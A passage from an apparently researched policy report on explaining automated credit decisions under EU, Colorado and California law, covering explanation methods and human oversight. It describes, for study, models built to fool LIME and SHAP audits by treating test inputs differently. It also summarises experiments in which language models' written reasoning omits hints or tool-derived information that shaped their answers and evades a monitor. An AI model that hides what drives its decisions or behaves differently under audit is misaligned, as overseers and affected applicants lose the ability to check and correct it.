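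The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further. A deployer must give notice before using an automated system that materially influences a decision about a loan, a job or another important service, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the deployer has thirty days to describe it in plain language, state the system's role and explain her rights. She can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. She can have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A federal refusal notice counts towards these duties if it also contains what Colorado requires.

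Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them. The duty to describe the system's inputs is narrower and covers only their types, categories and sources. A customer has to make a separate request to see the actual data.

California's new rules apply to fewer decisions than Colorado's but give consumers more information. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the clerk knows how to interpret the score, reviews it with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado requires only that the score be more than a minor factor and affect the outcome. A bank whose clerks review scores in this way would therefore owe the applicant a notice in Colorado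 but not under California's rules. Where California's rules do apply, she can learn how the system processed her data, including its parameters and its specific output. The bank must also generally let her opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards.

### What the provider must tell the bank

In Europe, the bank's information about the model's limits should come mainly from the provider. The AI Act's reason for this, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, is to address concerns about opacity and help deployers meet their own obligations. According to the recital, deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. The binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, sets a lower standard, which is that a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

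The provider must also supply instructions for use. The table lists what they must contain, with examples from the credit model and the words that limit each duty.

| Required content | Example for the credit model | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Whom the bank should contact about a fault | None |
| Intended purpose | Small consumer loans | None |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates in tests, those to expect in use, and what could change them | "known and foreseeable" circumstances |
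| Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Discrimination, including through foreseeable misuse | "known or foreseeable" circumstances |
| Capacity to help explain outputs | Whether the software can list the factors behind a score | "where applicable" |
| Performance for particular people or groups | Error rates for recent immigrants | "when appropriate" |
| Input data and data sets | Facts the bank must enter, and the past loans used for training and testing | "when appropriate" |
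| Help with interpreting outputs | What a score of 0.17 means | "where applicable" |
| Changes planned at the initial assessment | Retraining on new loans every year | "if any" |
| Human oversight measures | Tools that help staff understand a score | None |
| Computing needs, lifetime and maintenance | How often to install updates | None |
| Logs | How to collect, store and interpret them | "where relevant" |

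Several of these duties depend on what the provider already knows. A provider that never tested its model on recent immigrants has no error rate to report for them, and it can argue that the figure was not "appropriate". The word "foreseeable" limits this excuse. Any competent provider could foresee, even without testing, that a recession would affect a model trained on loans from good years. Colorado's statute is weaker because it requires developers to disclose only "known limitations".

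The provider also has some choice over how to measure accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 past borrowers, the model's error rate was 12%, but 56% of the people it would have refused were good customers. Article 13 requires the provider to state accuracy metrics but does not specify which ones, so instructions that gave only the 12% might well comply. The bank would then know that the model is usually right, but not that most of its refusals are mistakes. Technical standards could specify which metrics to report.

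A bank can use its position as a customer to ask for more, and has reason to, because it cannot give an applicant the main factors behind its refusal if the software does not produce them. Colorado addresses this problem by requiring developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their notices to consumers, and to tell them if any of it is withheld.

### What regulators can inspect

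Regulators can see much more than either the applicant or the bank. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the documentation must contain at least the elements listed in Annex IV. These include the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results.

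*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, the logs must record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so the bank's log might omit the applicant's details, the version of the model, her score or the clerk's response. Taylor Wessing gives the minimum storage period as six months, so if an applicant complains after a year, the log may no longer exist. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years.

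*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are not enough where people and AI systems decide together. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from people not using their power of oversight. In the bank's case, a log that shows a score followed by a refusal looks the same whether the clerk considered the case for an hour or just clicked a button.

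The AI Act sets out routes for gaining access to these records. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with the July 2026 changes marked up. An equality body investigating discrimination in lending can ask the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act, for documents it needs. The authority must provide them, obtaining them from the provider or the bank if necessary. If the bank used an agent built on a general-purpose model and the authority cannot get enough information about that model, it can ask the European Commission's AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. The 2026 changes also let the AI Office order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises directly and to explain them.

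### Trade secrets, privacy, security and gaming

Companies often have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable because of that secrecy, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a commercial credit model would probably qualify.

Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant should not be refused all information. Officials at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company can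 show them its formula without revealing it to competitors. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judge knew no more about the secret formula than the defendant did.

Colorado's approach is closer to the situation in *Loomis*. Its statute does not require a deployer to disclose a trade secret, but a deployer that withholds information must tell the consumer so. The statute does not provide for a judge to decide whether the trade secret claim is justified. The consumer cannot sue under the statute either, because only the state attorney general can enforce it.

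Privacy can conflict with explanation when the evidence concerns other people. The Austrian expert wanted other customers' scores, which would have helped the woman test the company's account. As with trade secrets, the CJEU held that the authority or court can examine such data even if she cannot.

The risks to security and of gaming justify secrecy for some systems more than for others. Colorado exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required programmes for cybersecurity, fraud prevention or the control of money laundering. Secrecy makes sense for a fraud detector, since a criminal who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it. It makes less sense for a credit score because, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, an applicant who pays off her debts to raise her score has also become a better risk. The argument has limits even in fraud detection, where a Dutch court struck down the government's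 SyRI legislation despite it.

Case-by-case balancing is fairer than a general exclusion, but it is slow, and few people would spend years pursuing a small dispute. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough. When the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling, the woman was still trying to have that ruling enforced in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

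### Visibility or selected communication?

These duties can be criticized for giving people selected information instead of letting them see for themselves. People who can inspect a company's records choose what to look at, and they may find something the company would prefer to hide. Under the laws on AI decisions, the applicant and the bank mostly receive an account written by someone else. The bank picks the reasons it gives the applicant for a refusal, and the provider, which wants to sell the model, describes the model's limitations to the bank.

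Some selection is unavoidable. The CJEU was right that a formula would not help most applicants, and few people would read the full technical documentation of a credit model. A short, accurate account of the decisive factors would help the woman at the bank more than the model's code. The criticism is strongest where nobody independent checks the selection, as in Colorado when a deployer claims a trade secret. It is weaker in the EU, where regulators can compare a company's account with its records, but only if they have enough staff and someone gives them a reason to look.

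BEUC therefore wants the applicant's explanation to serve as the first step of a complaint. It says the explanation should show her, for instance, whether the bank used a high-risk system without telling her or without effective human supervision. Otherwise, it warns, the right in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". The proposal gives explanations a clear purpose, but it relies on companies to supply evidence against themselves. A bank might readily tell her that her income was too low, but it is much less likely to volunteer that its clerks never overrule the model.

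### When the duties apply

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The table gives the main dates for the duties discussed here.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 notices, and formally the right to an explanation in Article 86 |
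| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's statute and California's rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 13 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 11 to 13 for high-risk AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices |

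The Article 50 notices concern contact with AI and AI-generated content. According to the European Commission, providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. If a chatbot took the woman's loan application, she should have learned that it was a machine. Article 50 would not require anyone to tell her that another system scored her, or why the bank refused her.

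Older high-risk systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start, the amended text, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The bank could install its credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires. The same provision seems to leave Article 86 with almost no effect for now, even though that article's start date has passed, because every credit model in use today counts as an older system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

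Until then, European applicants will depend mainly on the GDPR. Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend it, but the European Commission proposed changes in a separate package on 19 November 2025. As published, the proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. It would also let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person wants the data for purposes other than data protection. That could affect an applicant who asks for an explanation to dispute the rejection of her application.

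Colorado's start date could also slip. Its statute replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect, and DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new one. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company must file within 28 days of the state completing its rules. The state has now adopted those rules, which cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

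The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply. If the suspension still stands, banks in Colorado will have to follow the statute from January, but the state will not yet be able to penalise them for ignoring it.

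## Do explanations show how a system decided, and do they help the people who check it?

A law can require a bank to explain why it refused an application, but that does not make the bank's model easier to understand. If the model is a large neural network or combines hundreds of decision trees, the bank needs a separate method to work out which facts mattered. Most such methods are *post hoc*, meaning they are applied to a finished model. They feed it altered applications and infer reasons from how the score changes. The applicant, the clerk and the regulator all rely on that inference being right.

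### Three ways to explain one score

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a decision by imitating the model in its neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps. The software makes many altered copies of the woman's application, for instance with some of its facts changed, and runs each copy through the bank's model. It gives most weight to the copies that closely resemble her real application. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, to the scores. If *f* is the bank's model, *g* the simple formula and π(*z*) the weight of a copy *z*, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

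Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

while using no more than a set number of facts. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

This works if a complicated model behaves simply for cases similar to one applicant's. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it may not. No simple formula will then be faithful, though the software can measure how well its formula fits. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) objects that such local formulas can give widely varying estimates of how much a fact matters, even for a model with a single variable.

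LIME can be very good at exposing bad data. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of held-out test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason to classify a post as atheist, but a clerk would find it much harder to say whether three recent credit applications are a bad reason to expect a default.

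Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. In a credit model, they divide the gap between the applicant's score and some baseline among the facts about the applicant. The calculation amounts to adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each fact makes to the score (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

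Suppose a model for a risky type of loan uses only income and debt, and predicts a default risk of 0.30 for the average applicant. The predicted risk is 0.40 with the woman's income and average debt, 0.50 with her debt and an average income, and 0.70 with both of her own figures. Her income raises the risk by 0.10 if the software adds it first and by 0.20 if it adds it after her debt, so income contributes 0.15 on average. Her debt raises the risk by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so debt contributes 0.25 on average. Together, the two contributions account for the whole rise of 0.40.

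The bank could instead compare her with a typical accepted applicant, who has average debt but a much higher income.

| Facts taken from the woman's application | Risk, with the rest from an average applicant | Risk, with the rest from an accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Income now adds 0.30 or 0.50, an average of 0.40, while debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, an average of 0.20. The model and the application are the same as before, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income.

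Both answers are correct, because each uses a different comparison. US credit rules leave lenders a similar choice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official commentary on refusal notices suggests comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. A lender could therefore send the same applicant either of two honest notices. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) shows the effect in real credit records from a German data set, where baselines of zero or the average usually gave results that conflicted with those of other methods.

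How the software handles correlated facts affects whether a Shapley report can reveal discrimination. Suppose the data include an applicant's postcode, which directly affects the score, and ethnic origin, which is correlated with postcode but has no direct effect. To calculate the effect of leaving a fact out, the software has to replace it with other values. If it draws values that fit the applicant's other facts, Chen and colleagues explain, correlated facts share the credit, so ethnic origin can appear to matter. If it ignores the correlation, ethnic origin gets zero credit. A regulator who sees a zero for ethnic origin needs to know which method the bank used, because the second could hide discrimination by postcode.

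*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score would have been different if certain variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. An example is "had your debt been €6,000 lower, we would have accepted you". The software searches for the smallest change that would have led to a different result. A bank can give an applicant this explanation without revealing the model, and the applicant does not need to understand how the model works.

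However, everything else rarely stays the same. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone whose loan depends on his income and his length of employment. If the lender tells him to earn more and he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment falls and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, both figures improve and he needs a smaller increase than the explanation stated. To identify the "smallest change", the lender also has to decide how many months in a job count as much as €1,000 of income, and it could do so in its own interest. The advice also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model when he applies again.

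Counterfactuals can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. If changing only the applicant's race changes the result, the decision depended on race. But if the bank's explanation mentions only debt, race may still have mattered, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* concludes that statistics on many decisions are probably better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

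### Disagreement and deception

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often met such disagreements. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

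Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to several models. For a neural network trained on data from the COMPAS reoffending tool, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, perhaps because it contains twenty facts per person and the COMPAS data contains seven. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do.

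Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. But a bank can run all six and report whichever result suits it, which is a problem for regulators. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, though two methods can agree and both be wrong.

A dishonest bank could go beyond choosing a convenient explanation method and design its model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, test a model on artificial applications, which often look odd, for example because they combine facts that do not occur together. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect these artificial cases and treat them differently. One model, which used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, judged real applicants purely by gender but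 artificial ones by the size of the loan payments relative to income. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag gender as important for any of the applicants in the test.

The trick is the same as Volkswagen's emissions software, and it also requires deliberate fraud. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor can also use a simpler one and check what happened to real applicants. If a model accepts only men, the bank's records will show that, whatever explanation LIME produces.

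### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post hoc explanations. She reasons that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misleads in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

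Even an explanation that perfectly matches a model's predictions may not show how the model made them. Reoffending scores correlate with race because age and criminal record correlate with race. An explanation that used race could therefore predict the scores well even if the model never considered race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of mistaking such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning in its analysis of COMPAS.

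She proposes building models that people can read in the first place. One of her examples predicts rearrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can check the rules against his own record, and can object that they treat young men more harshly than young women. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the COMPAS answers wrongly, more than half of assessments will contain an error.

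Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age and income. She also argues that readability can improve accuracy, because it lets people notice faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data.

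Credit data offer a fairly good test of her claim. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good customer, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) starts from a 2015 comparison in which combinations of many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods. The table compares logistic regression, a weighted sum that a person can read, with three black boxes. CatBoost combines many decision trees, while TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 are general models trained on large collections of other tables. The last column shows how far each model underestimated the overall default rate, in percentage points averaged across 14 data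 sets.

| Model | AUC when 15% of borrowers default | AUC when 0.25% default | Underestimate of default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.08 |
| CatBoost | 0.770 | 0.683 | −1.27 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.778 | 0.715 | 0.68 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 0.718 | 1.42 |

The black boxes were clearly better at ranking borrowers when defaults were fairly common. When defaults were very rare, CatBoost did slightly worse than logistic regression, and the other two black boxes had a smaller lead. Logistic regression was also by far the best at predicting the total number of defaults, though Baesens and colleagues note that banks can correct this error in a separate step.

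Logistic regression is an old method, so the table probably overstates how much accuracy readable models lose. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable. On six of seven data sets, its accuracy score was above the best black box's or within 0.02 of it, and on the seventh it trailed by 0.064. Results in other fields are also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models lost a little accuracy, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. Rudin is right that nobody should assume a large loss, but "no loss" is also an assumption, which a bank can test by building both kinds of model on its own data.

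Readable models have limits. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that lists of rules and decision trees become harder to follow as they grow. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), even models designed to be interpretable can contain patterns that make no financial sense once they allow facts to interact. A readable model may also make its readers complacent. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to spot and correct the model's mistakes.

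Rudin's argument is therefore strong for credit scores and reoffending scores, which are based on a modest number of meaningful facts. It is much less useful for overseeing a general-purpose language model, because nobody knows how to replace one with a short list of rules.

### Does a language model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the bank used such a model as an agent, a supervisor could read, in plain English, the reasons it gave for recommending a refusal. The text is *faithful* if it includes what actually influenced the answer, but it may leave that out.

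In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the reasoning a model gives shows how it reached its answer. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%.

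Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He ran each question with and without a hint, and counted the hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where this happened, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates of acknowledgement.

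Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those indicating that the model had chosen the same answer before. The second kind is more worrying for a bank, because an agent that sees an earlier refusal in an applicant's file might repeat it and then give her income as the reason.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. In his own data, a second method of classification raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for hints that cited a professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. A rule that required 90% faithfulness, for example, would mean very little unless it also specified the test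 and the method of classification.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiment, reports an overall rate of 55.4% for such mismatches. A bank that keeps only the agent's answers would lose much of the evidence.

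Agents raise a further difficulty because they find much of their information themselves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning admitted to tailoring it. All 15 models admitted this less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

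Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect the tailoring. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, well above chance but far from dependable. When the information came through a tool, letting the monitor read the reasoning as well as the answer made no detectable difference. An agent that handles loans would get most of its information through tools, from bank statements, credit records and emails.

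Reasoning can also mention an influence and still mislead the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of the cases analysed for Claude Sonnet, the model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the answer. This looks responsible to anyone who has not seen the original instructions. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so.

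A model's uncertainty may give supervisors some sign of which reasoning to distrust. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers. In one Qwen model, less faithful answers were also more likely to be wrong, but this link was weaker in other models and almost absent in some settings.

Written reasoning can still be useful. If an agent writes that it refused the woman because of her surname, the bank has learned something important and should act on it. The bank learns much less from reasoning that mentions only her income, because her surname may still have affected the decision.

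### Looking inside the model

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to avoid this problem by studying a network's internal calculations instead of its account of them. With *activation patching*, a common technique, an auditor could run the bank's model on two applications that differ only in postcode, then copy the values from one part of the network in the first run into the same part in the second. If the second score moves towards the first, that part probably helps to carry the effect of the postcode. This is experimental evidence rather than a correlation, because the auditor changes values inside the model and observes the result.

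*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such findings are not yet reliable enough to certify anything. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare. In activation patching, measuring the effect in probabilities instead of the network's raw outputs can change which parts of the network seem most important. The altered inputs may also be unlike anything the model normally sees, a weakness that LIME shares.

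Other techniques can also mislead. A *probe* tests whether a concept, such as ethnic origin, can be read from a network's internal values, but a network can contain information that it never uses. Researchers can also break those values into *features* that seem to stand for single concepts, but a feature may not respond to every example of its concept. An auditor who saw no activity in an "ethnic origin" feature therefore could not rule out that ethnic origin affected the decision.

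Lan and colleagues recommend checks such as running the method on a random model, trying many different inputs and reporting failures as well as successes. They want researchers to develop these checks into shared guidelines, but warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist. For now, interpretability is most useful to an auditor who already suspects a specific problem and has access to the model's internals. The auditor can use it to find evidence of that problem, but not to show that the model has no problems.

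### The person who is supposed to notice

The AI Act requires human oversight as well as explanations. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the bank, the clerk should therefore be able to recognise a bad score and reject it.

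Experiments give reason to doubt that explanations will help people check a system's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and to answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

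Those participants were not professionals deciding about real applicants. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, came closer to the clerk's situation. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. For some the system was designed to be fair and for others it discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. They were not necessarily careless, because discrimination shows up as a pattern across many applicants and a clerk who considers one file at a time has little chance of seeing it.

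Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. A clerk is therefore more likely to improve a decision if he has information the model lacks, for instance that an applicant has just started a better-paid job.

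Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when using them to check the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze. By that standard, "two missed payments in March" is a more useful explanation than a list of Shapley values, because the clerk can check the payments against the March statements but has nothing to check the values against.

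In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies information and public policy, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He thinks oversight rules may even do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

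Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They think a person can oversee a system effectively if he has enough power over it, adequate access to the relevant facts, control over his own behaviour and the right intentions. The clerk who receives only a number lacks adequate access, and he also lacks power if his managers penalise him for overruling the model. A bank could fix both problems. This only partly answers Green's objection, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had the power to reject discriminatory advice and often followed it anyway.

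Green's demand for evidence is easier to adopt than the rest of his proposal. A bank could add applications with deliberately wrong scores to its clerks' ordinary work, much as airport security services test screeners with fake weapons, and count how many the clerks catch. If they catch almost none, the bank should not tell its supervisor that a human checks every decision.

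## What must trustworthiness mean before a regulator can test it?

Suppose the bank plants wrong scores in its clerks' work to test them, and they catch six in ten. The regulator can't tell whether the bank has passed, because the AI Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't say how many errors an effective overseer catches. Most government requirements for trustworthy AI have the same gap. Before a regulator can test for trustworthiness, someone has to choose what to measure and what result is good enough.

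### Two lists

Much AI policy starts from one of two lists. An expert group advising the EU drew up the first, the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The second is NIST's 2023 list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Subject | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works safely | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
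| Whether people can find out about it | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Who answers for it | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Equal treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
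| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |

The lists overlap heavily, but the EU group's is broader because it includes benefit to society, including future generations. A credit model could do well on everything NIST names and still fall short by the EU group's list because of the energy it uses.

NIST says more about what to do when the characteristics conflict, but its advice supports two different approaches. It asks organisations to balance the characteristics against each other, and also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them. A regulator who followed the first idea would let a very accurate model be somewhat less private, while one who followed the second would set a minimum for each characteristic and fail any model that missed one. NIST does not choose between them, and leaves metrics and thresholds to human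 judgment. It acknowledges that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it.

The EU group turned its list into a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) quote a question from an early version of the checklist. Developers had to say whether they could tell if their system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions", and had to decide for themselves what amount was unacceptable.

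### From a word to a test

A value word becomes enforceable in four steps. The table follows accuracy through them, using the bank's credit model.

| Step | Example | Who chooses under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | EU legislators, in Article 15 |
| Measure | The share of all decisions that are wrong | The provider, unless it follows a standard that names a measure |
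| Threshold | No more than 15% | Usually the provider |
| Evidence | A test on 10,000 past borrowers | The provider, whose records regulators can inspect |

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This stops a provider from changing them after seeing the results, but not from choosing lenient ones at the start.

The choice of measure can matter more than the threshold. In the earlier test on 10,000 past borrowers, the model was wrong about 12% of them, which would pass a 15% limit. But only 1,000 of those borrowers defaulted, so a bank that lent to everyone without a model would have had a lower error rate of 10%.

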